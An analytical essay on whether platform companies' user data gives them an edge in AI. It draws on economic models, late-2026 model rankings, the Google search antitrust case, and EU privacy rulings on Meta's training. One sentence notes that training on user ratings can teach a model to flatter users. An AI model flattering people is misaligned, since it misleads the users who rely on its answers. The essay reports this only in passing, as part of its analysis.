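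| **Total for a long-standing customer** | **$19** | **$16** |

The newcomer wins new customers because its better model outweighs the incumbent's extra data, but it can't win the incumbent's long-standing customers. If learning from all users were worth $7 to the incumbent's customers instead of $5, the incumbent would win the new customers too.

Learning from many users' data protects an incumbent when a newcomer's product would still improve substantially with more data. Once more data adds little, a rival with a tenth of the users can offer nearly the same benefit. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright explain that a smart thermostat needs only a few days to learn when a household likes the heating on, so a new brand can soon catch up. Driver-assistance systems keep benefiting from more data for much longer, because they must handle rare situations on the road.

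Within-user learning makes an incumbent's existing customers hard to win over but gives it no head start with new ones. When an assistant also learns across users, customers may need to guess which one other people will choose. Someone who expects to be stuck with an assistant for years would like to choose the one that will attract the most users and improve fastest. If everyone expects that to be the famous company's assistant, the company could keep its lead even against a better newcomer.

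The effect of a platform company's data advantage on safety depends on whether the company learns from all its users or about each one. Learning from all users could help it build a more capable model, while learning about each user mainly makes its business more secure. Competition sceptics think a more secure business could give it time for testing.

### A flywheel that leaves the model unchanged

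Useful experience can also build up at a company that only rents a model. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a two-period market in which a developer licenses its model to a second company, the deployer, which turns it into an app. A rival developer enters in the second period. As people use the app, the deployer's staff learn how the developer's model behaves, where it fails and how to test it, which makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt next time. Xu and colleagues call this a data flywheel, although they assume the base model itself does not improve.

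The developer chooses a licence fee and a level of openness. Openness means how much it publishes to help others adapt the model, from documentation and tools to the model's parameters. Publishing more helps the deployer now, but some of the same material will make it easier to switch to the rival later. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays with the first when:

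$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1$$

Here *k* is the strength of the flywheel, *Q*₁ is how much the deployer invests in adapting the AI model in the first period, and η₁ is the developer's openness. In the formal model, people use the app more when the deployer invests more, so *Q*₁ also measures use. The deployer stays if its experience with the first AI model is worth at least as much as the published help in moving to the second.

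The developer has three strategies. With Harvest, it charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the deployer leave later. With Defend, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, to make leaving harder. With Dominate, it charges a low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience that is costly to abandon. The paper illustrates the choice with fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and openness between 0 and 1.5. Its formulas give these results for three strengths of flywheel:

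| Flywheel strength (*k*) | Best strategy | Fee | Openness | Investment and use in period 1 | Deployer in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Stays |

A stronger data flywheel doesn't always lead to more use or more secrecy. At medium strength, the developer publishes very little and the deployer invests least. At high strength, the developer can publish more again, because the deployer has too much experience to let it go to waste.

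In this model, a company can keep its customers for years without gaining any capability from their data, so a flywheel in the market is not evidence that user data is making AI more powerful. The paper doesn't estimate how strong the effect is in practice. Customers who stay may simply prefer the better product, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest a direct test: give teams different amounts of experience with one AI model, then compare how much work each needs to adapt it to a new task. The lock-in also weakens if the teams' knowledge carries over to other AI models.

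### Why copying data doesn't use it up

Data is non-rival, meaning one company can use it without leaving less for anyone else. If Google trains on a Reddit post, OpenAI can train on the same post and learn just as much. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society can therefore gain a lot when many firms use the same data, but that firms may hoard it because sharing could help a competitor replace them.

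An owner can still keep non-rival data to itself. Google's click logs would be just as useful to Google if a rival had a copy, but Google would lose the advantage of being the only company with them. This affects the safety argument because sharing a useful dataset could make several developers more capable while reducing the leader's advantage.

Exclusive access to data matters most when the data has no good substitute. A start-up can buy or make a replacement for much of a platform's data, but it would find it much harder to reproduce twenty years of rare search queries, or the private user history that lets an assistant personalise its answers.

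### Who leads in late 2026

If large stores of user data decided who built the best models, Google and Meta would probably lead, with Microsoft and Amazon close behind. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale for rough comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores about 130 and GPT-5 (2025) about 150.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top later that month. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 when the leaders were at 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in that month's *Epoch Brief* that this was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

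Other tests give somewhat different rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first on the firm's own index in late October, but Google had released that model only to selected users, and its rivals' November models were not yet out. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, then tested the newer models on 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and found Google well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters blocked some of the tasks, so the gap in underlying ability may be larger than the gap in scores.

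| Company | Main source of user data | Results, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions with Claude | Claude Fable 5.2: 174 on Epoch's index; 16.4% on GDPx |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-6.2 Astra: near the top of Epoch's index with Fable 5.2; 19.3% on GDPx |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Android, Gmail | Gemini 4 Argon: 166 on Epoch's index; Gemini 4 Carbon: 10.9% on GDPx |
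| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Muse Wonder: 1659 on an Artificial Analysis test of office work |
| Moonshot | Chats with Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1678 on the same test; Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1609 |

Meta's models reached the frontier in October, according to the headline of Forlini (2026), *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, makes an assistant but has nothing like Meta's social networks. Its model, Kimi, still did slightly better than Meta's on the office-work test and clearly better than Google's. On the usual version of this rating scale, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of comparisons. But one test can't establish a general ranking, and Kimi ranks below Google's best model on GDPx.

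These results are good evidence that a company doesn't need a search engine or social network to lead in AI. Anthropic has never had either. Since 2025 it has trained on its users' chats and coding sessions when they allow it, but it built competitive models long before it had a large consumer audience. The results also suggest that a huge platform doesn't guarantee a lead, since Meta had billions of users while its models trailed.

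We can't tell from the ranking alone how much Google's data helped. Google might have ranked much lower without the data, if other problems were holding the company back. Changes within one company over time are better evidence, because many other things stay the same. Google and Meta both moved closer to the frontier in 2026 without a comparable jump in users, so something else must explain most of the change.

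The two leaders' histories also suggest that methods drove their progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, compared each laboratory's progress on Epoch's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data is sparse, and others think AI coding agents were speeding up Anthropic's research by then. Neither explanation depends on having more consumer data.

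### More developers, but few owners of computing power

Market figures also show that newcomers can enter. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. It also tracks an "economic frontier", the best performance a customer can buy at each price. The number of developers on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model typically stays there for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

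Some of the eight developers may not make the most powerful models, because a cheap, weaker model can also be the best available at its price. But a developer can be dangerous without having the most powerful model. GLM 5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese laboratory without a large social network or search engine. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. On cybersecurity tests, Mantell and Stewart put it six to seven months behind the best models that companies keep private. Removing a platform's data advantage would not stop smaller developers from gaining capabilities like these.

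Critics can reply that the successful laboratories still depend on platform companies. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has also been a major investor. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, which had contracted to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Moonshot is also backed by a platform company, Alibaba, whose annual report for the year to March 2024 records an investment of about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot.

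This dependence is on a few companies. The three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026.

User data may therefore have its largest effect through profits. Google and Meta use what they know about people to sell advertising, and the profits help to pay for chips. A company could gain a great deal from user data this way without training a model on it. If so, platforms do have a lasting advantage in AI, as the critics say, but it doesn't come mainly from training data.

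Money from other sources can serve the same purpose. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (Linford, 2026), a daily news digest, links to a report that the company raised $81 billion. That is about a fifth of what the five large firms spent on capital projects in 2025. The money makes Anthropic less dependent on its earlier investors, though much of it will probably go to the cloud and chip companies that already supply Anthropic.

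### Where user data could matter more

User data may improve assistants and agents more than base models. In the Google search case, the court found that click data helped choose the pages that AI answers draw on but was not used to pre-train the base model. Post-training also relies more on people's reactions to answers than pre-training does.

A fairly small amount of such data can make a large difference. In an early example, described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers to tens of thousands of prompts. After training on their work, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so user data helped, but OpenAI needed thousands of requests rather than billions.

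More user data doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but call OpenAI's latest models "extremely unpleasant to work with". They blame intense reinforcement learning combined with poor examples of good behaviour. OpenAI has more chatbot users than almost anyone, so its problem seems to be how it chooses or uses the data. Training on users' ratings can also teach a model to flatter them.

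User data could matter more for agents, because an agent may work for hours on a task that no program can grade. If an agent plans a business trip, the traveller may accept the plan, change the hotel, or give up and call a travel agent. Each reaction is evidence of how good the plan was, and a company that runs the traveller's email, calendar and booking service can see it. A laboratory without those services can hire people to test trip plans, but it would struggle to match the data from millions of real trips.

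Agents still have much to learn. Hong gave six models real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Mantell and Stewart report that in an earlier round, the best models did well on clearly defined coding and data analysis but struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. If records of people doing such work turn out to be what agents need to improve, Microsoft and Google have an enormous supply in their office software, though privacy rules and business contracts may prevent them from using much of it. Anthropic and OpenAI are collecting similar records from programmers, who were among the first to hand long tasks to agents.

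## What the Google search case showed about user data and AI

A ranking of AI models can't show how good Gemini would be without Google's data. To judge that, outsiders need to see how Google uses the data, and companies rarely let them. *United States v. Google* is the main exception, because the government could demand internal documents and question Google's executives and engineers under oath.

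The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, saying it was illegally protecting its search monopoly by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make Google the default search engine. After a trial in autumn 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled for the government in August 2024. He found that the contracts, which covered half of all US searches, had kept rivals from collecting the data they needed to improve.

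A second trial in April and May 2025 was about remedies. No witness in 2023 had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, but the first witness in 2025 put it at the centre of the case. By then tens of millions of people were asking chatbots for information they used to get from search engines. The government feared that Google would carry its dominance into AI and wanted it to share, among other things, the user data that trains its AI models, so both sides had to argue about what that data does for a model.

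### Why rare searches need so much data

Google's staff had explained the value of clicks to one another for years, writing in one internal document that "the source of Google's magic is this two-way dialogue with users." The company uses data from its users to decide which pages to visit, how often to revisit them, which to keep in its index and how to rank them.

A Google witness described Navboost, one of the company's main ranking systems, as "just a giant table" that records which results people clicked for each query. It is part of a larger log called Glue, which also holds the user's location and device type, the other features on the results page, and how long people hovered or stayed. Navboost uses 13 months of data, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

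A table of past clicks is only useful for queries that people have typed before, so the size of the log matters most when a query is rare. Suppose people choose between two pages, and 60% prefer the better one. If Google has received the query 160 times, the chance that the better page has not won a majority of the clicks is less than 1%. Bing, with a sixteenth of the volume, has received it ten times, and the chance is about 37%. If Google has received the query 16,000 times and Bing 1,000 times, the better page has almost certainly won a majority on both.

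According to a Google document, rare queries make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries. In a sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people typed into Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both. Bing also struggles with local questions, where the right answer can change from one street to the next, and with recent events, where it can depend on the date. For example, someone who searches for "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September.

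### Better results from a hundredth of the data

RankEmbed, a newer ranking system, makes scale look less important. It is a deep-learning model that matches queries and pages by meaning, so it can find a good page even when the page and the query use different words. A table with no entry for "gauge on heating keeps dropping" can't help with that search, but a model that has learned from other searches may connect the phrase with a page about boiler pressure.

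Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. The improvement was especially large for rare queries, where a shortage of data hurts most. If the amount of data were the only obstacle, Bing could probably train a similar model, since it collects about a sixteenth as much as Google. A sample of Google's searches may still be more varied than anything Bing could assemble. Google also trained RankEmbed on paid human raters' scores of search results, and a rival can hire raters too.

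Judge Mehta found in 2024 that language models had reduced search engines' need for user data but had not replaced that data. In 2025, a Microsoft witness testified that generative AI had not made up for Bing's lack of fresh, local and rare-query data.

The court discussed an estimate by Allcott and colleagues of how much Google's data would help Bing. Using desktop searches, they calculated that access to the data would raise Bing's click-through rate (the share of people shown a link who click on it) from 23.5% to 24.8%. In what they called a more speculative exercise, they estimated that this would move Bing's market share by only about 1%. Judge Mehta thought the gain might be larger on phones, where Bing has very few users. He also considered it far from established at what point extra data stops being worth much. Still, the estimate suggests that an enormous increase in data would make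 an established search engine only slightly better.

### What Google puts into Gemini's pre-training

Google's clearest advantage in pre-training is its collection of web pages. The exact size of Docjoins, the repository it trains Gemini on, is redacted in the public record, so nobody outside the case can calculate how far it exceeds Common Crawl, a free web archive. The usual comparison counts only the three billion documents in one Common Crawl release, which probably understates the archive's size. *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (Durrett, 2025), the slides he presented as the government's AI expert, puts Common Crawl's total for 2024 at about 27 billion pages. Developers discard most of what they crawl, so the number of good pages matters more than the total.

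Google's popularity with users helps it collect those pages, even though the pages themselves are public. An internal Google proposal, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), credited the size of the collection partly to publishers' willingness to let Google's crawler in so that they would appear in search results. A new AI company can't offer publishers the same audience. But Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that publishers don't often admit Google while shutting out everyone else, and Judge Mehta found little evidence of how common it was. (Publishers' ability to refuse Google is a separate matter.)

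Google considered pre-training Gemini on what people search for and click on, but decided that the benefit wasn't worth the cost, according to Eli Collins, a Google vice president. Testimony from Microsoft and OpenAI indicated that they don't pre-train on such data either. Google's decision is the closest thing in the public record to an experiment on whether this data improves a model, but only the conclusion is public, and it comes from an executive of the company on trial. It could mean that the data hardly improved the model, or that it helped but was too expensive or raised too many privacy problems.

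Clicks could also affect pre-training indirectly, by influencing which pages Gemini learns from most. In June 2024 a Google employee wrote in an email that the team had "just got approval to use several Search signals to help Gemini pretraining". A search signal is a score that Google's search engine gives a page, such as for its quality or how likely it is to be spam. The employee expected the signals to help the team favour "good, authoritative pages" over "spammy, untrustable ones".

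A developer can do this without adding search logs to the training text, by changing how often each page appears in it. If two pages start with equal weight, and the developer triples the weight of one, a medical reference page, and halves the weight of the other, a page full of adverts, the medical page will appear six times as often as the other.

The email shows that Google had approved some signals and planned to experiment with them, but not whether the experiments worked. This is narrower than Durrett's claim that the email proved Google had approved using user data to build Gemini's base models. The signals may also have contained little information about users. Judge Mehta found that Google builds its quality measures largely from sources other than user data, such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it.

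Some of the signals attached to Google's web collection come from user behaviour. But according to the internal proposal, Google's search division was "clearly not willing" to share those with any other product. So there were barriers to using this data even inside Google, at least when the proposal was written.

In a companion filing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) made the broader claim that Google pre-trains its base models on user data through Aquarium, a dataset of question-and-answer pairs. Elsewhere in the filing, it describes the pairs as derived from web documents. If Google wrote or generated the questions from those documents, the pairs may contain no user data, but questions taken from real searches would show the model what people want to know. The department also says that Google further pre-trains the version of Gemini behind its search summaries on users' queries, but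 the amount is blacked out.

Both filings are one side's advocacy, and Judge Mehta accepted Google's account that it doesn't pre-train the base models on clicks and queries. That account doesn't rule out further training on queries for a search product.

### What search data does for AI answers

Google's search team adapts Gemini to write AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page. The adapted models belong to a family called MAGIT, which Google fine-tunes on "Search data". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Google director testified that this training uses samples of users' search sessions and quality signals based on user feedback. But Judge Mehta wrote that the government had never explained what kind of search data Google used for MAGIT, how much it used, or how much the data mattered.

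Another model, Tangram, uses signals from Glue to decide whether a search should get an AI Overview. People's past clicks therefore help determine when Google shows an AI answer, and so how many people see a wrong one. Google's chief executive testified that AI Overviews had 1.5 billion users.

Google's search engine helps its AI most visibly through grounding. Without retrieved documents, language models do reasonably well on subjects that appear often in their training data but struggle with obscure ones. Search engines often have too few clicks on those same subjects to work well. OpenAI's Nick Turley estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on uncommon information. Durrett cited a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 38.2% correctly without searching.

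FastSearch, the tool that grounds Gemini, is faster than Google's main search engine, but it retrieves fewer documents and its results are worse. It relies on signals from RankEmbed, a ranking system that needs relatively little click data, and the click data that helps to ground Gemini seems to come mainly through that system.

Other companies can't use FastSearch directly. They can pay for Vertex AI, a cloud service that gives them information from Google's results but not the ranked results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the service also worked only with Google's own models at the time of the trial. Google built a custom search connection for Meta but turned OpenAI down in 2024. When Anthropic asked for a deal later that year, Google recognised that helping AI competitors in this way could threaten its own products.

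The Gemini app also gets material that Vertex customers don't, including results from the Knowledge Graph, a database of five billion people, places and things with 500 billion connections between them. The Knowledge Graph gives Google a real advantage, but Reid testified that click and query data plays no "particularly meaningful" role in building it. Google builds it from web pages and data feeds, with the help of thousands of employees and contractors. To copy it, a rival would need money and time more than Google's search logs.

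OpenAI aimed to answer 80% of searches with the index it was building, but Turley said the remaining 20% were much harder because the useful pages are obscure and OpenAI may not know they exist. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, told the judge that AI companies already had excellent language models and that only their small search indexes kept them from seriously challenging Google.

Google's data advantage could make its products safer than a rival's in one respect, because better grounding makes an assistant less likely to invent a drug dose or send someone to a clinic that has closed. It could also make an agent more useful for harmful research by helping it find obscure information. It would do much less to improve a model's ability to write code that breaks into a computer.

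### Why Durrett and Hitt could both be right

Lorin Hitt, Google's economics expert, argued in a report before the hearing that AI developers had "many sources of accessible, high-quality, and substitutable data". Durrett said this was wrong because Hitt had left out Google's search index and the use of user data in filtering training pages and in AI Overviews. He also said that experts widely considered synthetic data experimental, so Hitt could not count on it as a substitute. Google, Meta and SpacexAI have since listed synthetic data among their training sources, which weakens that objection.

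Hitt testified that Google's models had no distinct advantage over competitors' on tests of factual accuracy and other technical abilities. Newcomers such as DeepSeek and Grok had reached the top ten within months. There was little sign in these results that search data had given Google a large lead.

Hitt also conceded that the Gemini app relies heavily on search, that it gets better web results than Google's Vertex customers do, and that no competitor has both Google's index and its ranking signals. Durrett declined to say that Google's AI products were better than anyone else's, saying only that a better search index should logically lead to better answers.

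The two experts mostly answered different questions. Durrett showed that Google uses its search engine to build and run its AI, and Hitt showed that Google's AI was not clearly better than its rivals'. Both findings can be true if the data helps only a little, or if it helps a lot but Google is behind in other ways.

Judge Mehta found that the government had not established that Google's advantage in search data gave it an advantage in the quality of AI answers, and added that the evidence, if anything, suggested the opposite. He therefore refused to make Google share Gemini's training data, but ordered it to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) again listed the "compelled sharing of certain user data" among the remedies in a December opinion.

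The government had the burden of proof, so part of this finding means only that its evidence was too weak. A safety researcher can't conclude from that that the data is harmless. If there were a 40% chance that search data had made Gemini much more capable, the government would probably lose on that point, but a regulator might still want to know about that possibility.

The comparison with rivals also can't show how good Gemini would have been without the data, and average scores could hide a benefit on local, recent and obscure questions. Reid gave some evidence of a benefit when she testified that AI Overviews invent facts less often than other language models. Her claim is somewhat more believable because it was awkward for a Google executive to make at that trial. But she attributed the difference to the system's heavy reliance on web pages when it writes, and Google had deliberately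 given up some creativity to get it. A rival with a decent index could make the same choice.

Google's size in search also hadn't brought it the most chatbot users. The company estimated in March 2025 that people sent about 140 million queries a day to the Gemini app and 1.2 billion to ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had more records of conversations with an AI than Google did, and such records are much closer than clicks to the data needed for post-training.

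The two sides finished gathering evidence in April 2025, and Google's practices may have changed since. The company's later EU filing for Gemini 3 Pro lists user data as a training source but gives no amount. Google still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in autumn 2026, which fits Judge Mehta's finding.

His finding is harder to apply to Meta or ByteDance. A click contains almost no language and is useful mainly for judging other things, such as web pages. A model can learn to understand and imitate a Facebook post or a TikTok video, so a company could reasonably decide against pre-training on clicks and still gain a good deal from posts and videos.

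## Whether platform companies face fewer checks

Platform critics can concede that user data improves a model only a little and still think platforms are more dangerous developers, because they also argue that platforms face fewer checks. A check is anything inside or outside a company that can delay, change or stop the building or release of a model. The critics argue that a platform company already owns much of what other developers have to ask for, so fewer people can refuse it. This is true of some checks, but others constrain platforms more than they constrain laboratories.

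### Training on a company's own users

A developer that wants a newspaper's archive has to negotiate with the newspaper, but a platform company already has a contract, which it wrote, with everyone who posts on its service. To train on their posts, it publishes new terms, notifies its users and sets a start date, and it includes anyone who does nothing. A user can object, but one person's refusal has almost no effect on the company, so a user has less leverage than a publisher, which bargains for thousands of articles at once.

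In the EU, a company also needs a legal basis to use personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. If it relies on consent, each person has to say yes. If it relies on "legitimate interest", it can use the data without asking, provided that the purpose is real, the data is necessary for that purpose, and people's rights don't outweigh it. The choice affects how much data the company can use. Suppose that 5% of 100 million users would agree if asked, and 5% would object if told. The company could then use 5 million people's posts under consent, or 95 million people's under legitimate interest.

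Meta chose legitimate interest. In March 2024 it told its Irish privacy regulator that it wanted to train on adult Europeans' public posts, and it planned to start that June. The regulator and others objected, so Meta postponed. The Irish regulator asked the EU's board of privacy regulators for an opinion, which took until December. Meta returned with a revised plan that let users object and removed some identifying details, according to a court judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer group. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the training began on 27 May 2025. Privacy regulators therefore delayed Meta by 11 months, but only in its use of Europeans' posts, and Meta released several new Llama models in the meantime.

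The consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused on 23 May 2025. Taylor Wessing explains that Meta persuaded the judges it had considered alternatives, such as synthetic data, and that none would work as well. The judges also gave weight to the posts already being public. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), a law firm's account that welcomes the ruling, adds that the court thought six weeks was long enough for users to decide whether to object.

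The court also held that users who post sensitive information about themselves, such as their health or religion, have chosen to make it public. If someone else posted it, the person concerned has to ask for its removal, which is difficult to do without knowing the post exists.

Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids gatekeepers, the large platforms the EU has designated for special duties, from combining personal data across their services without consent. Judges in Cologne decided that the rule covers only linking data about the same person. They acknowledged that some German scholars read it more broadly, and that one of its aims was to stop platforms from profiting by pooling data. Because the proceedings were urgent, they could not consult the European Commission or the EU's highest court. Mondaq's *AI models may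 be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that the ruling is preliminary and does not bind other courts.

EU lawmakers have since debated whether to write the court's approach into the GDPR. The Commission proposed an article expressly allowing AI training on the basis of legitimate interest. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* reports that the member states want to reduce it to a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force. This change would not itself ban such training, because the Cologne court relied on the GDPR's existing general rule, which would remain without the new article. The headline of Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* is therefore misleading.

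Users' objections work only if they are made before a model is trained on their posts. The Hamburg data protection authority warns that current technology cannot remove a post's influence from a model after training.

### Training on chats

Laboratories with popular assistants can change their terms too. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off, but it excludes business customers by default. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' chats until 2025, when it asked users to accept new terms in a notice that had the training option already switched on. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep their chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic also excluded business customers.

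Both companies gave consumers a way to refuse, but the Hamburg data protection authority wrote in May 2025 that people could not object to Meta's training on their chats with its assistant. Italy's competition authority seems to have understood this differently, since ICLE reports that the authority mentioned an opt-out in individual WhatsApp chats. The Cologne case did not cover these chats.

The law may be easier on AI laboratories than on platform companies when they train on user data. The Cologne court suggested that a company may have less to explain when it uses data to improve the same product that collected it, because users would expect that. A ChatGPT user can guess that OpenAI might use their conversations to improve ChatGPT, but someone who posted holiday photos on Facebook in 2012 could hardly have expected Meta to train a separate AI model on them.

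### Publishers who try to opt out

A website owner can use robots.txt, a file on the site, to tell automated crawlers which pages they may copy. Google also offers a separate setting for publishers who want to stay in its search results but keep their pages out of its AI training. At the 2025 remedies trial, DeepMind's Eli Collins testified that this setting covered only DeepMind's own training, Alba reports in *Google can train search AI with web content after AI opt-out*. After receiving a Gemini model, Google's search division could train it further on the excluded pages for use in search. A publisher could prevent that only by leaving Google's search index.

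Collins also confirmed the figures in a Google document from August 2024. Google had started with 160 billion tokens and removed 80 billion because publishers had opted out. The original 160 billion is about 1% of the text that Meta used for Llama 3, so the document probably describes one collection rather than all of Google's training data. Still, publishers had tried to withhold half of that collection, and Google's search division could use that half.

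OpenAI has less power over publishers than Google does. It uses one crawler to collect training data and another for ChatGPT's search feature, so a site can block the first without disappearing from ChatGPT's answers. Even a site that blocks both still gets visitors from Google. This could change if more people use ChatGPT to find websites, because publishers would then lose more by blocking OpenAI.

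### Who pays and who votes

An independent laboratory that loses money has to persuade someone else to cover the loss, and that funder can ask for something in return. Meta can cover its AI losses with advertising revenue. It was investing $65 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, and had forecast revenue of $2–3 billion from its generative AI products that year. An independent laboratory with the same figures would have had to raise more than $60 billion from others.

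Meta's shareholders can object to its spending, but they can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a special class of shares with ten votes each. If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, and his carry ten votes each while the rest carry one, he has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. Zuckerberg had about 61% of the vote in 2025. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no such arrangement, so their shareholders could replace the people in charge. Founder control is therefore a reason to worry about only some platforms.

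Independent laboratories answer to more outsiders than platform companies do. In 2025 OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for its services, and Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, because OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

Outside investors don't necessarily use their influence to make a laboratory more careful. OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit to control the company and put the public's interests ahead of investors'. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, offered jobs to him and to any staff who followed, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. In this case, OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft and on its own staff weakened the nonprofit's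 check on the company.

Anthropic gave the power to choose a majority of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. No large platform company has anything similar. The trust's value as a check depends on whether the trustees would use that power when shareholders stood to lose a lot of money.

### Releasing AI inside an existing app

A platform company can use a software update to put an AI assistant in front of people who never chose to try one. If an app has 2 billion users and 1% of them tap a new button in the first week, 20 million people have used the assistant, some of them probably by mistake while trying to search their old messages.

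Meta AI's place in WhatsApp's search bar is the best-studied example. Italy's competition authority opened a case in July 2025 over possible tying, which means requiring people to take one product to get another. As ICLE explains, the authority has to show that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users can't get WhatsApp without the assistant, and that the arrangement could shut out rivals. EU authorities have won similar cases. They found that Google's deals to preinstall its search engine and browser on Android phones made phone makers less willing to install alternatives and users less likely to download them.

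The Italian authority also worried that Meta would gain from a data feedback loop if it trained on chats that begin in WhatsApp.

The case grew when Meta changed its terms for businesses in October 2025. Companies could still use WhatsApp for AI customer service, but not to offer a general AI assistant as their main product. ChatGPT and Copilot have other ways to reach people, but smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia had relied on WhatsApp. The Italian authority imposed interim measures, and the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority opened their own inquiries. Meta argued that it had built the service for businesses to talk to customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources.

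Competition cases are a weak check on unsafe releases. The officials want to know whether Meta has excluded rivals and don't test whether its assistant gives dangerous advice. Meta could satisfy them by letting users remove the button or by readmitting other assistants, without doing any more safety testing.

The EU has gone further with Android, which around 60% of Europe's mobile users have. Google's Gemini can respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and operate other apps, while assistants that users install themselves mostly can't. In July 2026, the European Commission required Google to open 11 such features to rivals, most of them by August 2027 (*Alphabet specification proceedings*).

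This reduces Google's advantage in distribution, but it also lets more companies' agents send messages and place orders on people's phones. The Commission has allowed for some of this risk. Users must agree to each assistant's access, and for five of the most sensitive features Google may accept only services that meet privacy and security standards. Independent certifiers will assess applicants alongside Google and have four weeks to finish each assessment. An independent laboratory may therefore have to pass an outside inspection before its agent can control an Android phone. The Commission describes no such certification for Gemini.

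### Checks that weigh more on platforms

The GDPR applies to laboratories as well as platforms, but platforms hold more personal data and so face more legal risk under it. In February 2026, a court in the German city of Naumburg ruled on Meta's Business Tools, software that other websites use to send Meta information about their visitors. The court ordered Meta to stop the processing and delete the data it had collected, and awarded two people €1,200 and €1,250 (Oberlandesgericht Naumburg, *Schadensersatz wegen unerlaubter Datenverarbeitung durch Meta*, 2026). Meta can easily afford those two awards, but if a million people won the same amounts, it would owe more than €1.2 billion.

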